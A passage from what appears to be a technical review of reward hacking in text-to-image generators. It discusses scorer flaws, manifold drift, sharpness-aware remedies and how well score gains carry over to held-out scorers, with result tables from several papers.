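| D | 0.2808 | 0.32 | +1.57 |

With a multiplier of 100 in the Bradley–Terry formula, the spread scores imply that 99.9% of people would prefer D to A, while the close scores imply that only 52% would. The advantages are the same in both cases, so training pushes towards D equally hard. Wang and colleagues call this an illusory advantage.

They express the effect as a factor of $1/\text{std}(r)$ in the gradient, which is correct but easy to misread as giving the close group a larger update than the spread group. The differences from the mean shrink along with the spread, so both groups get updates of the same size, but the close group's update rests on much weaker evidence. If that evidence were pure noise, the updates would point in different directions for different prompts and mostly cancel. A consistent bias, such as a slight preference for strong colour, points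 the same way every time, and the division scales it up to a full-size update wherever nothing else separates the images.

The team trained FLUX.1 with Flow-GRPO on 5,000 prompts, making eight images per prompt. With HPSv2 as the reward, the score kept rising while the images collapsed into severe oversaturation at around step 160. With UnifiedReward, the images drifted more gradually into an unnaturally dark style. HPSv2 scores also varied less within each group of images, as the explanation would predict, though the two scorers differ in many other ways. Training on HPSv2 lowered the GenEval score from 62.9 to 59.3 out of 100 but slightly raised PickScore and ImageReward, which were not used in training.

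Pref-GRPO, the proposed remedy, has a vision-language model compare every pair of images in a group and rewards each image with the share of comparisons it wins. The method still divides by the spread, now of the win rates. If the model ranks the four close images strictly, their win rates are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, no matter how similar the images look. Trivial gaps can therefore still produce full-size updates, but using win rates limits the effect of an extreme score. In a group of eight, one image with an extremely high score can reach an advantage of 2.65, while the top image in a strict ranking by win rate gets 1.53.

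A control experiment helps separate the effect of win rates from that of the new judge. The team converted UnifiedReward's own scores into win rates and trained on those, which largely removed the drift toward darkness in the sample pictures. The team's own test, UniGenBench, uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to check images for 600 prompts against specific requirements. The score on this test rose only from 63.6 to 64.3. Replacing the converted scores with a model that compares pairs of images directly raised it to 69.5, so most of the measured gain came from the better judge. In another run, the team reversed a random 10% of the verdicts, and the score fell by only 1.5 points. Random errors seem to do little harm here, so consistent errors are the more likely cause of the problem.

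### Images the base model would not make

Ideal reward training only reweights the base model's probabilities, so an image with a probability of zero would stay at zero. But real training adjusts the network's weights, which can lead it to produce images that the base model never would.

Han, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization*, build an account of reward hacking on this difference. They treat the images that the base model can produce as a smooth surface, $\mathcal M_0$, inside the much larger space of all possible images. Let $F(\theta,x_1)$ be the image that a network with weights $\theta$ makes from the starting noise $x_1$. One small training step on a loss $\mathcal L$ shifts that image in some direction, part of which may run along the surface and part at right angles to it. Their theorem says that if the right-angle part is not zero,

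$$\Pi_{N}\,D_\theta F(\theta_0,x_1)\big[\nabla_\theta\mathcal L(\theta_0)\big]\neq 0,$$

then every sufficiently small step takes the image off the surface. Here $\theta_0$ is the base model's weights, $D_\theta F$ converts a change in the weights into a change in the image, and $\Pi_N$ keeps only the part at right angles.

The condition is sufficient for drift, but Han and colleagues do not claim that every update meets it. It applies to any loss, including that of ordinary fine-tuning on good pictures, so the theorem alone cannot explain why preference training would do more damage. The theorem also does not give the distance from the surface or show that the new image is worse, and the team accepts that leaving the surface can help when the base model is weak. The surface is an idealisation. A smooth flow from random noise gives every region of image space at least a tiny probability,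 so strictly speaking no region is outside the model's range. The practical concern is images that the base model would almost never make.

Experiments with a frozen generator support this looser reading. In *MIRA*, Zhai, Singh and colleagues (2025) studied methods that optimise only the input noise and leave the network's weights unchanged, so every result is an image that the base model could in principle produce. They still found reward hacking. When an existing method optimised the aesthetic score for "generate an image of a fly", the resulting image scored well but showed no fly. Zhai and colleagues argue that scorers learn from the usual output of generators and become unreliable on anything unusual. They added a penalty for moving away from the base model's usual images, and people preferred the results to those of earlier methods in about 80% of comparisons.

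Han and colleagues also give a more specific reason to distrust preference pairs. FlowDPO, the flow-matching counterpart of Diffusion-DPO, measures the network's error in predicting the direction between image and noise. This error is $\ell^w$ on the preferred image and $\ell^l$ on the rejected one, and training roughly lowers $\ell^w-\ell^l$. The network can lower this difference by predicting the preferred image better or the rejected image worse. The error on the rejected image can keep growing indefinitely, and increasing it doesn't show the network what to draw instead.

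They first tested this on points in three dimensions, where distance from the surface is easy to measure. The preferred regions were two bumps on a curved sheet. After training with a weak tie to the base model ($\beta=1$), FlowDPO placed 92% of its samples over the bumps, and not one of them lay on the sheet. With $\beta=100$, 88% stayed on the sheet but only 43% were over the bumps. Their own method, ThermoDPO, reached 93% and 92%. Its loss, in the version they used, is

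$$\mathbb E\Big[\tau\log\Big(1+e^{(\Delta^w-\Delta^l)/\tau}+e^{(1-t)^2\ell^w/\tau}\Big)\Big]$$

where each $\Delta$ is the trained network's error minus the base model's, $t$ is the amount of noise, and $\tau$ is a temperature. The first exponential carries FlowDPO's comparison. The second grows when the network predicts the preferred image badly. At a low temperature the larger exponent dominates, so training cannot profit from the comparison for long while its predictions of good images fall apart. Simply continuing ordinary training on the preferred examples, with no use of the rejected ones, did nearly as well in this test, at 94% and 88%.

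That simple baseline did even better on real images. The team trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on preference pairs for legible text and tested it with three held-out scorers.

| Training | Text accuracy (target) | GenEval | HPSv3 | UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.59 | 0.63 | 8.68 | 3.03 |
| Preferred images only | 0.74 | 0.70 | 9.59 | 3.19 |
| FlowDPO | 0.70 | 0.46 | 6.83 | 2.89 |
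| FlowDPO with KL penalty | 0.92 | 0.62 | 8.58 | 3.09 |
| ThermoDPO | 0.87 | 0.65 | 9.46 | 3.16 |

FlowDPO improved text accuracy but worsened every other score. ThermoDPO improved all four scores, but training only on preferred images did better on every held-out scorer. ThermoDPO ranks first in the paper because the overall score averages percentage gains and includes the text accuracy that training targeted. In a comparison on 30 prompts, people generally preferred ThermoDPO's image quality to that of the other methods.

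These results use a guidance strength of 4.5. Guidance strength controls how much the sampler exaggerates the prompt's influence. At a strength of 2.0, FlowDPO scored 7.18 on HPSv3, compared with 5.38 for the base model. Whether training appeared to raise or lower the HPSv3 score thus depended on a sampling setting separate from training. All of the experiments used fixed sets of pairs, so they do not test methods such as Flow-GRPO, which score new images throughout training.

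Han and colleagues expect drift to be easiest to notice with a reward like text recognition, which doesn't measure most of the picture. PickScore scores the whole image, so a generator trained on it can drift and still produce pleasing images as its score rises.

### Steep slopes

The gradients that DRaFT, ReFL and AlignProp take from a scorer have a well-known weakness. An attacker can use an image classifier's gradients to find a change to a photograph that is too small to see but makes the classifier report a different object. Kim and Sim, in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, presented at the CVPR conference in 2026, argue that reward hacking works the same way, with the generator as the unwitting attacker. They measure the risk by a scorer's sharpness:

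$$S=\mathbb E_x\Big[r(x)-\min_{\|\epsilon\|<\rho}r(x+\epsilon)\Big]$$

This is the largest drop in score that a change $\epsilon$ smaller than $\rho$ can cause, averaged over images. If an image scores 0.30 and an almost identical one scores 0.24, the sharpness there is at least 0.06, even though people would see little difference in quality. Searching every neighbour of an image is impractical, so Kim and Sim take a single step of length $\rho$ in the direction that lowers the score fastest.

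When Stable Diffusion 1.5 was trained with DRaFT on HPSv2, image sharpness had a correlation of −0.80 with PickScore and −0.67 with ImageReward, the two scorers used as stand-ins for human preference. These correlations fit the argument but do not establish the cause, since anything else that changed steadily during training would show a similar correlation.

Their remedy trains on the worst score in the neighbourhood instead of the score itself:

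$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb E\big[r\big(x_0(\theta+\epsilon_\theta)+\delta,\;c\big)\big]$$

At each update, training adds a small change $\delta$ to the image and a small change $\epsilon_\theta$ to the generator's weights, both chosen to lower the score. It rewards only the quality that survives both changes, and the scorer needs no retraining.

The results are good, but they fit the explanation less well. On the HPSv2 test prompts, AlignProp alone raised the training reward from 23.6 to 24.9 and ImageReward from −0.07 to 0.03, but lowered PickScore from 20.6 to 20.2. With the flattened reward, PickScore reached 21.5 and ImageReward 0.53, but the training reward also rose, to 32.0. If flattening only removed false gains, the training reward should have risen less than with AlignProp alone. Flattening seems to have made AlignProp a better optimiser in general. ReFL without flattening scored higher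 than AlignProp with flattening on all three measures. In a study with larger generators, 17 people preferred the flattened versions in 57% to 68% of comparisons, depending on the generator, the training method and the question. Kim and Sim consider that study too small to settle anything.

Sharpness cannot be the whole explanation, because DDPO never used a scorer's gradients and still produced eight turtles under a misspelt caption.

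### One generator, four rewards

Hong and colleagues made the broadest comparison of how different rewards affect the same generator. They used reinforcement learning to train Janus-Pro-1B, a small model that builds images from discrete tokens instead of by removing noise. One run used HPSv2 as the reward. Another used Grounding DINO, a detector that looks for the objects named in a text. A third used ORM, a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt, and the last combined HPSv2 with Grounding DINO. Training lasted about 3,000 steps, but the curves for HPSv2 stop at 1,200 because its scores began to collapse soon afterwards.

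Each reward mainly improved scorers of its own kind. Training on HPSv2 raised HPSv2 and the aesthetic score but lowered the measures of correct objects and agreement with the prompt. Training on Grounding DINO or ORM steadily raised the training reward but lowered HPSv2, the aesthetic score and DeQA, which measures technical quality. PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward did not rise consistently in any run. The combined reward gave steadier and more moderate gains, but its images were still oversaturated. With the larger Janus-Pro-7B, training on Grounding DINO also raised ORM, presumably because both respond to recognisable objects.

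None of the four rewards prevented structural damage. The team found bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. To test whether scorers rate such images lower, they collected 202 pairs of images, each with one clean and one damaged image for the same prompt. For each pair, a scorer got one point if it rated the clean image higher and half a point for a tie.

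| Scorer | Clean image higher | Tie | Damaged image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 0.80 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| HPSv2 | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 0.51 |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
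| MANIQA | 80 | 0 | 122 | 0.39 |

The sampling error is about 3.5 percentage points, so HPSv2 and DeQA did no better than guessing. The aesthetic predictor and MANIQA, another scorer of technical quality, scored the damaged image higher more often than not. Grounding DINO and ORM usually gave both pictures the same score, but when their scores differed, they scored the clean one higher about three times in four. In one pair, for rubber-soled shoes and a wooden chair, HPSv2 gave 0.336 to the damaged picture and 0.329 to the clean one, and the other two scorers gave both pictures the same score.

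ArtifactReward, at the top of the table, is Hong and colleagues' own scorer. It uses Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model with seven billion parameters, to answer whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts. The score is the probability of "no" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". The team did not retrain the model, but they improved the wording of the question automatically, using about 200 labelled images. In each round, they used a language model to analyze the mistakes and generate new wordings, then carried the best ones into the next round. They don't say whether they kept those images separate from the test pairs, so 0.80 may be somewhat too high.

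They then repeated the training runs with ArtifactReward as an extra reward and tested the resulting models on WISE. In this benchmark, GPT-4o grades images for consistency with the prompt (70% of the total score), realism (20%) and aesthetic quality (10%).

| Training reward | Realism, 1B | Total, 1B | Realism, 7B | Total, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.355 | 0.278 | 0.547 | 0.469 |
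| HPSv2 | 0.452 | 0.359 | 0.475 | 0.451 |
| HPSv2 + ArtifactReward | 0.576 | 0.380 | 0.661 | 0.488 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.410 | 0.329 | 0.517 | 0.469 |
| Grounding DINO + ArtifactReward | 0.555 | 0.382 | 0.630 | 0.494 |
| ORM | 0.475 | 0.370 | 0.580 | 0.485 |
| ORM + ArtifactReward | 0.560 | 0.396 | 0.636 | 0.512 |
| HPSv2 + Grounding DINO | 0.481 | 0.379 | 0.570 | 0.516 |
| HPSv2 + Grounding DINO + ArtifactReward | 0.577 | 0.401 | 0.647 | 0.523 |

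Adding ArtifactReward raised the realism and total scores in every case. It lowered aesthetic quality somewhat in the runs that used HPSv2. When it was added to HPSv2 alone, the 1B model's aesthetic score fell from 0.61 to 0.55.

The same table gives mixed evidence of hacking. Every reward improved the 1B model on WISE, including its realism, even without ArtifactReward. The falling curves on other scorers and the distorted limbs had suggested a decline. But the 1B model was weak to begin with, and a generator can pick up new faults while improving overall. The 7B model had less to gain. Training it on HPSv2 lowered both realism and the total, while training it on Grounding DINO lowered realism and left the total unchanged.

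EvalAlign, another benchmark, grades how faithful images are to reality. Hong and colleagues found that the original four rewards barely changed the 1B model's score (between 0.76 and 0.78, against 0.76 for the base model), while ArtifactReward clearly raised it (to between 0.88 and 0.93). EvalAlign and ArtifactReward both rely on vision-language models, so a bias shared by such models could account for part of the rise.

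### What reward hacking looks like

The visible changes depend heavily on the reward, and the same few recur across generators and training methods.

| Visible change | Training reward | Generator |
|---|---|---|
| Oversaturated colours, vivid backgrounds | HPSv2 | FLUX.1, Janus-Pro |
| Unnaturally dark pictures | UnifiedReward | FLUX.1 |
| Sparse scenes centred on the requested objects | Grounding DINO, ORM | Janus-Pro |
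| Duplicated limbs, bent objects, merged bodies | HPSv2, Grounding DINO, ORM | Janus-Pro |
| Huge lettering, little scenery | Text recognition | FLUX.1 |
| The requested number written in the picture | Similarity to LLaVA's description | Stable Diffusion |
| No trace of the requested subject | Aesthetic score | Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
| Almost completely black pictures | Darkness | Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
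| Unrequested people, anime style | Latent reward model | Stable Diffusion 3.5 |

The black pictures come from a stress test by Zhai and colleagues, who rewarded images only for being dark. When the prompt was for a white cat, the cat vanished. The score was accurate, because a black rectangle is dark. But the reward left out everything else the user wanted, so a more accurate measure of darkness would not have helped.

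The failure in the last row of the table is the hardest to detect, because each picture may be fine on its own. In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a reward model on top of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. It scores the generator's compressed representation directly, which saves the compute needed to decode it into pixels. On HPSv3's test pairs, it agreed with people 75% of the time, one percentage point less than HPSv3. The team then used it to train the same generator with a fast variant of Flow-GRPO. By step 780, the generator had begun adding people to scenes whose prompts did not mention any, and had shifted towards anime or illustration when the prompt did not specify a style.

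The team traced the extra people to the reward model, which tended to give higher scores to images with humans in them. A single anime-style portrait can be a good image and show no sign of a problem. The pattern appears when one compares many images with their prompts, or with the base model's output for the same prompts. PickScore, which the team had kept out of training, rose with the reward at first, then levelled off or fell. A KL penalty and tighter limits on the size of each update delayed the drift.

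## Measuring whether a gain carries over to other scorers

The team could find the turning point in that run only because they scored images from many checkpoints. A transfer curve plots these measurements, with the training reward on the horizontal axis, a held-out scorer's score on the vertical axis, and one point for each checkpoint. While the curve rises, at least part of the gain carries over to the held-out scorer. Where it flattens or turns down, the generator is still improving on its training reward but no longer on the held-out scorer.

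### The transfer curve

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues introduced this measurement for image generators in *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* (2024) and named it cross-reward generalisation. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on the aesthetic score while tracking ImageReward, on HPSv2 while tracking PickScore, and on PickScore while tracking HPSv2.

Their baselines were AlignProp and two versions of DDPO. The original version updates the generator twice for every 256 images it samples, and the faster one updates it 100 times. Their method, TDPO, also makes 100 updates, but it trains a small extra network (the critic) to estimate a separate reward for each denoising step. A variant called TDPO-R reinitialises the critic's active neurons every ten rounds of sampling.

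In all three pairings, TDPO and TDPO-R kept the held-out score higher than the baselines did as the training reward rose. The faster version of DDPO needed fewer images than the original to reach a given reward, but it transferred worse. TDPO and TDPO-R kept their advantage on eight animals absent from training and on four prompts about colour, count, composition and location. In the aesthetic-score runs, resetting the critic's active neurons improved transfer more than a KL penalty did, while resetting its dormant neurons made transfer worse. Zhang and colleagues list a single random seed for these runs, so it is hard to know how much the curves would vary across repeated runs.

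Methods have to be compared at equal training reward because they learn at different speeds. Comparing them at equal steps favors slow learners, and a method that learned nothing would show no drop in held-out score. Suppose that after 1,000 steps method A has raised the reward by 2 points and lowered a held-out score by 0.10, while method B has raised the reward by 0.5 points and lowered the held-out score by 0.05. B has the smaller drop so far, but it has lost 0.10 per point of reward and A only 0.05, so B will probably have the larger drop by the time it reaches the same reward.

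Zhang and colleagues also compared images from checkpoints whose average aesthetic score was about 7, all generated from the same starting noise. AlignProp's images shared one painting style. DDPO's looked like photographs with similar sunlight and grassy backgrounds, even when the prompt was "shark" or "fish". TDPO produced both paintings and photographs, with more varied backgrounds.

Many papers instead plot each score against training steps. When Liu and colleagues tested whether their latent reward model could train other generators that share its compressed representation, they plotted PickScore and the training reward in separate panels, and both rose throughout. Plotting PickScore against the training reward would give a transfer curve and show whether each extra point of reward brought a smaller gain in PickScore than the last, which is hidden in the separate panels.

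The same test can be applied without any training. *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling* (Riise, Kaya and Papadopoulos, 2025) uses scorers to search for good images from Infinity-2B, a generator that builds a picture from tokens in 13 stages, from coarse to fine. Random search is ordinary best-of-N. Beam search keeps a few partly built pictures, completes each in several ways, scores the completed pictures and continues from the beginnings of the highest-scoring ones. The results below are from DrawBench, with the aesthetic score guiding the search.

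| Search | Images scored per prompt | Aesthetic (target) | CLIPScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 6.06 | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| Random | 54 | 6.92 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| Random | 195 | 7.08 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| Random | 390 | 7.19 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| Beam | 54 | 6.94 | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| Beam | 195 | 7.38 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Beam | 390 | 7.75 | 0.67 | 0.95 |

With 390 images, both searches lower CLIPScore to 0.67, but beam search raises the aesthetic score by 1.69 and random search by 1.13. The two rows with 54 images give a fairer comparison because their aesthetic scores almost match. There, beam search is ahead by 0.01 on CLIPScore, which could be rounding, and by 0.07 on ImageReward. The ImageReward gap is small but about the same at every budget.

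A transfer curve can also show a decline that a before-and-after comparison would miss. *VaLoP* (Kim, 2026) studied reward guidance, which leaves the generator's weights unchanged and adjusts the unfinished image at each denoising step in a direction that should raise the score. The existing method StitchVM finds this direction with a network that predicts the final score from a noisy image. Kim used StitchVM to steer Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium towards a higher HPSv2 score at three guidance strengths.

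| Strength | HPSv2 (target) | Aesthetic | CLIPScore | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.302 | 5.967 | 29.02 | 22.58 | 1.126 |
| 200 | 0.402 | 6.102 | 28.97 | 23.69 | 1.449 |
| 400 | 0.417 | 5.939 | 28.64 | 23.56 | 1.408 |
| 800 | 0.417 | 5.789 | 27.76 | 23.16 | 1.265 |

Doubling the strength from 400 to 800 did not raise HPSv2 and lowered every other score, which appears as a vertical drop on a transfer curve. Every held-out score was highest at a strength of 200 or less. But PickScore and ImageReward were still well above their unguided values at 800, so a paper that compared only those two settings could truthfully report that both held-out scores had improved.

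Two methods can be compared without matching their target scores exactly if one scores higher on both the target scorer and the held-out scorers. Kim's own method, VaLoP, predicts a score from the slightly less noisy image one step ahead and works out how to change the current image to raise that score. At its lowest strength, VaLoP reached 0.428 on HPSv2, and it beat StitchVM at all three of StitchVM's strengths on both HPSv2 and the four held-out scorers.

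### Scorers optimised against scorers reported

Most papers print a table instead of a curve. Each row names the scorer that the researchers optimised for through training, selection or guidance, and each column names a scorer they used to grade the images. Where the row and column name the same scorer, the entry shows whether the optimisation worked, and the other entries show whether the gain carried over.

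A clear example is *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps* by Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind HPSv3. They generated 96 images from FLUX.1 for each DrawBench prompt and kept the one ranked highest by a scorer, which they call a verifier. Three of the verifiers were single scorers. The fourth, an ensemble, ranked the images by each of those three and kept the one with the best average rank. They then had Gemini 1.5 Flash grade the chosen images from 0 to 100 on accuracy to the prompt, originality, visual quality, internal consistency and emotional resonance, and averaged the five grades.

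| Selected by | Aesthetic | CLIPScore | ImageReward | Gemini grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 5.79 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 84.29 |
| Aesthetic | 6.38 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 86.04 |
| CLIPScore | 5.68 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 86.15 |
| ImageReward | 5.81 | 0.74 | 1.58 | 87.09 |
| Ensemble | 6.06 | 0.77 | 1.41 | 88.18 |

Selecting by aesthetic score raised that score from 5.79 to 6.38 and lowered CLIPScore from 0.71 to 0.69. Selecting by CLIPScore raised CLIPScore and lowered the aesthetic score to 5.68. ImageReward was the only single verifier that did not lower any score. The ensemble used the first three scorers to choose its images, so although its results look the most balanced, only its Gemini grade is held out.

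Ma and colleagues call the damage in the second and third rows verifier hacking, a term they coined for an earlier experiment with a generator that draws ImageNet categories, such as dog breeds. In that experiment, they kept the images that a classifier assigned most confidently to the requested category. The classifier scored images one at a time and could not reward variety, so the selected images became more alike as they searched through more images.

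On DrawBench, the hacking was mild. The Gemini grade rose even when selection lowered CLIPScore. Ma and colleagues attribute this to selecting only from the base model's own images, which may match the prompt poorly but are unlikely to look terrible. This explanation is plausible, but the grade is only a proxy for human opinion, and only one of its five parts concerns the prompt. An attractive image that ignores half the prompt could still gain on the other four parts.

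T2I-CompBench is a stricter test of whether an image matches its prompt. It checks for the requested colours, shapes, textures, numbers and arrangements. Selecting by aesthetic score lowered the texture result from 0.63 to 0.58 and slightly lowered four of the other five results, while selecting by ImageReward raised all six.

Ma and colleagues also tried searches that stay close to one starting noise, hoping that smaller moves would overfit the verifier less. This didn't help much on DrawBench. With the aesthetic verifier, the two local searches reached aesthetic scores of 6.33 and 6.31, compared with 6.38 for random search. Their CLIPScores were 0.69 and 0.70, and their Gemini grades were slightly lower than with random search. The local searches seem to have overfit the verifier less mainly because they didn't raise its score as much.

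Guidance can do more harm than selection because it pushes the sampler towards images the base model might not have produced. Kim's main table includes a standard baseline, diffusion posterior sampling (DPS). At each step, DPS estimates the finished image, scores that estimate, and backpropagates the score's gradient through the generator to adjust the sample. The table below gives the changes on DrawBench when DPS guided two generators towards higher HPSv2 scores. Kim ran DrawBench with three random seeds and GenEval with three or four. The columns headed "noise units" give each change divided by $\sqrt{s_0^2+s_1^2}$, where $s_0$ and $s_1$ are the standard deviations across seeds without and with guidance.

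| Scorer | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Noise units | FLUX.1 | Noise units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 (target) | +0.075 | over 40 | +0.022 | 4.3 |
| PickScore | +0.89 | 12 | −0.01 | −0.1 |
| ImageReward | +0.143 | 3.4 | −0.073 | −0.5 |
| Aesthetic | +0.079 | 2.3 | −0.289 | −6.6 |
| CLIPScore | +0.19 | 0.9 | −0.62 | −1.3 |
| GenEval | +0.017 | 0.9 | −0.027 | −1.9 |

Every held-out score rose on Stable Diffusion and fell on FLUX.1. However, only the fall in the aesthetic score is clearly real, because the falls in PickScore and ImageReward are smaller than the differences between seeds. There was also less gain to carry over on FLUX.1, where HPSv2 rose less than a third as much as on Stable Diffusion. If PickScore had risen in the same proportion to HPSv2 as it did on Stable Diffusion, it would have gained about 0.26 on FLUX.1, or 1.6 noise units. Its failure to rise is therefore only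 weak evidence of poor transfer.

The generator alone does not explain the result. VaLoP guided the same FLUX.1 towards the same scorer and raised HPSv2 to 0.328, compared with 0.320 for DPS. PickScore also rose from 22.79 to 23.12, and ImageReward from 0.995 to 1.190. The aesthetic score still fell, from 5.729 to 5.590.

Tables like this one rarely compare methods at the same target score, which makes some of the results hard to interpret. When the aesthetic score was the target on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, DPS raised it to 5.88, with a CLIPScore of 28.30. VaLoP raised it to 6.17, with a lower CLIPScore of 27.22. With only one row per method, we can't tell whether VaLoP transfers worse here or has gone further along the same trade-off between the two scores.

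### The Flow-GRPO table

The Flow-GRPO experiments come closer to a matched comparison. Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on each of three rewards, with and without a KL penalty, and the two runs in each pair ended with nearly the same task score. They measured task performance on the task's own test prompts and all other scores on DrawBench.

| Training reward | KL penalty | Task score | Aesthetic | DeQA | ImageReward | PickScore | UnifiedReward |
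|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | – | 5.39 | 4.07 | 0.87 | 22.34 | 3.33 |
| GenEval | No | 0.95 | 4.93 | 2.77 | 0.44 | 21.16 | 2.94 |
| GenEval | Yes | 0.95 | 5.25 | 4.01 | 1.03 | 22.37 | 3.51 |
| Text recognition | No | 0.93 | 5.13 | 3.66 | 0.58 | 21.79 | 3.15 |
| Text recognition | Yes | 0.92 | 5.32 | 4.06 | 0.95 | 22.44 | 3.42 |
| PickScore | No | 23.41 | 6.15 | 4.16 | 1.24 | 23.56 | 3.57 |
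| PickScore | Yes | 23.31 | 5.92 | 4.22 | 1.28 | 23.53 | 3.66 |

Training on GenEval raised the base model's GenEval score from 0.63 to 0.95, both with and without the penalty. Without the penalty, DeQA fell from 4.07 to 2.77 on its five-point scale, ImageReward fell from 0.87 to 0.44, and the other three scores also fell. The GenEval reward did not discourage this loss of quality. With the penalty, ImageReward and UnifiedReward rose above the base model's scores, PickScore did not change, DeQA fell by only 0.06, and the aesthetic score fell from 5.39 to 5.25.

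The result for text recognition was similar but milder. Training without the penalty raised accuracy from the base model's 0.59 to 0.93 but lowered all five DrawBench scores. Adding the penalty reduced accuracy by one point and prevented nearly all of the drop in DrawBench scores, leaving only a small fall in the aesthetic score.

The last pair, trained on PickScore, does not fit the pattern. Its PickScore column only tests new prompts, and the other four columns are the held-out scorers. All four held-out scores rose without the penalty, and the aesthetic score was higher than with it. But the unpenalised run still counts as reward hacking under Liu and colleagues' definition, because its pictures converged on a single style. They suspect that the quality scores held up because PickScore overlaps with the scorers used to check it. Even an independent scorer would not detect a loss of variety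 if it graded one image at a time. The penalty preserved the variety, but the training reward was 0.10 lower than without it.

Liu and colleagues conclude that their method improves the target with very little reward hacking. The penalised rows support this for the average image, but the team acknowledges that hacking still occurs on some prompts.

All these changes are relative to the base model. As in the FlowDPO experiments, that model's scores depend on the strength of guidance, which is how much the sampler exaggerates the prompt's influence. *DiffusionNFT* (2025) presents another reward-training method and compares it with Flow-GRPO, starting both from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with guidance off. The paper also gives the base model's scores with guidance on.

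| Generator | GenEval | Text accuracy | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, guidance off | 0.24 | 0.12 | 20.51 | −0.58 |
| Base model, guidance on | 0.63 | 0.59 | 22.34 | 0.85 |
| Flow-GRPO, trained on GenEval | 0.97 | 0.30 | 21.78 | 0.74 |
| DiffusionNFT, trained on GenEval | 0.98 | 0.36 | 21.92 | 0.68 |

Training on GenEval improved every measure compared with the first row, and ImageReward rose by more than a point. It lowered all three held-out scores compared with the second row, and roughly halved the accuracy of written text. Both comparisons are legitimate, because the first isolates what training added to the starting generator, and the second is closer to what a user would notice, since people normally run this model with guidance on.

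### Putting changes in comparable units

Noise units show whether a change is larger than chance would produce. Liu and colleagues' table gives no spread across seeds, but Kim's runs used the same base model and the same 200 prompts, so their spread can serve as an estimate. By that estimate, the aesthetic score's fall of 0.14 in the penalised GenEval run is about four noise units, and PickScore's rise of 0.03 is less than half a unit. These figures are rough because an estimate from three seeds can easily be wrong by half, the two teams' base scores differ somewhat, and changing the sampling seed alters scores less than a new training run would.

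Noise units do not measure the size of an effect, because they grow with the number of images. Averaging over more prompts shrinks the noise, so a trivial improvement can reach ten units if the test is large enough. To measure size, one can compare the two generators prompt by prompt. Let $\Delta_k$ be the difference that scorer $k$ gives between their images for one prompt. Then

$$d_k=\frac{\text{mean}(\Delta_k)}{\text{std}(\Delta_k)},\qquad T_k=\frac{d_k}{d_{\text{target}}}$$

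The first quantity is the average gain divided by how much the gain varies between prompts, so it has no units. The second is a standardised measure of transfer. It is 1 if the gain is as large on the held-out scorer as on the target, 0 if the held-out score does not change, and negative if the held-out score falls.

Papers seldom report $d_k$, but dividing the statistic from a paired t-test by $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of prompts, recovers it. Kim reports these statistics for the step from StitchVM to VaLoP on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, at equal strength, with HPSv2 as the target and 200 prompts. Dividing them by $\sqrt{200}\approx14.1$ gives the fourth column below.

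| Scorer | StitchVM → VaLoP | Raw gain | $d_k$ | $T_k$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 (target) | 0.358 → 0.382 | 0.024 | 0.93 | 1 |
| PickScore | 23.28 → 23.79 | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Aesthetic | 5.505 → 5.665 | 0.160 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| CLIPScore | 28.63 → 29.06 | 0.43 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| ImageReward | 1.322 → 1.339 | 0.017 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

CLIPScore's raw gain was 18 times HPSv2's, but its standardised gain was only about a seventh of HPSv2's, small enough that it could be chance. PickScore showed most of the improvement and ImageReward almost none. Guidance does affect ImageReward, though, since StitchVM had already raised it from 0.995 to 1.322 before VaLoP began. A low $T_k$ can also come from a noisy scorer, because random variation between prompts increases the denominator of $d_k$ even when the average gain is real.

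Another approach asks how much of the possible gain a held-out scorer received. It needs a table in which every scorer takes a turn as the target, such as Ma and colleagues' results on FLUX.1. Selecting by CLIPScore itself raised CLIPScore by 0.11. Selecting by aesthetic score lowered it by 0.02, or 18% of that amount. The same calculation for every pair gives:

| Selected by | Aesthetic | CLIPScore | ImageReward |
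|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic | 100% | −18% | 3% |
| CLIPScore | −19% | 100% | 41% |
| ImageReward | 3% | 27% | 100% |

These shares clearly show the conflict between looks and prompt-matching. They also show that transfer can differ by direction, since gains from training on CLIPScore carried over more to ImageReward than the reverse. The percentages are approximate, especially for CLIPScore, which the paper rounds to two decimals.

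Shares can also mislead when a method barely improves the score it targets. StitchVM raised FLUX.1's aesthetic score by only 0.16 when targeting that score, and lowered it by 0.23 when targeting CLIPScore. The resulting share of −140% reflects the weak aesthetic guidance as much as the harm from targeting CLIPScore.

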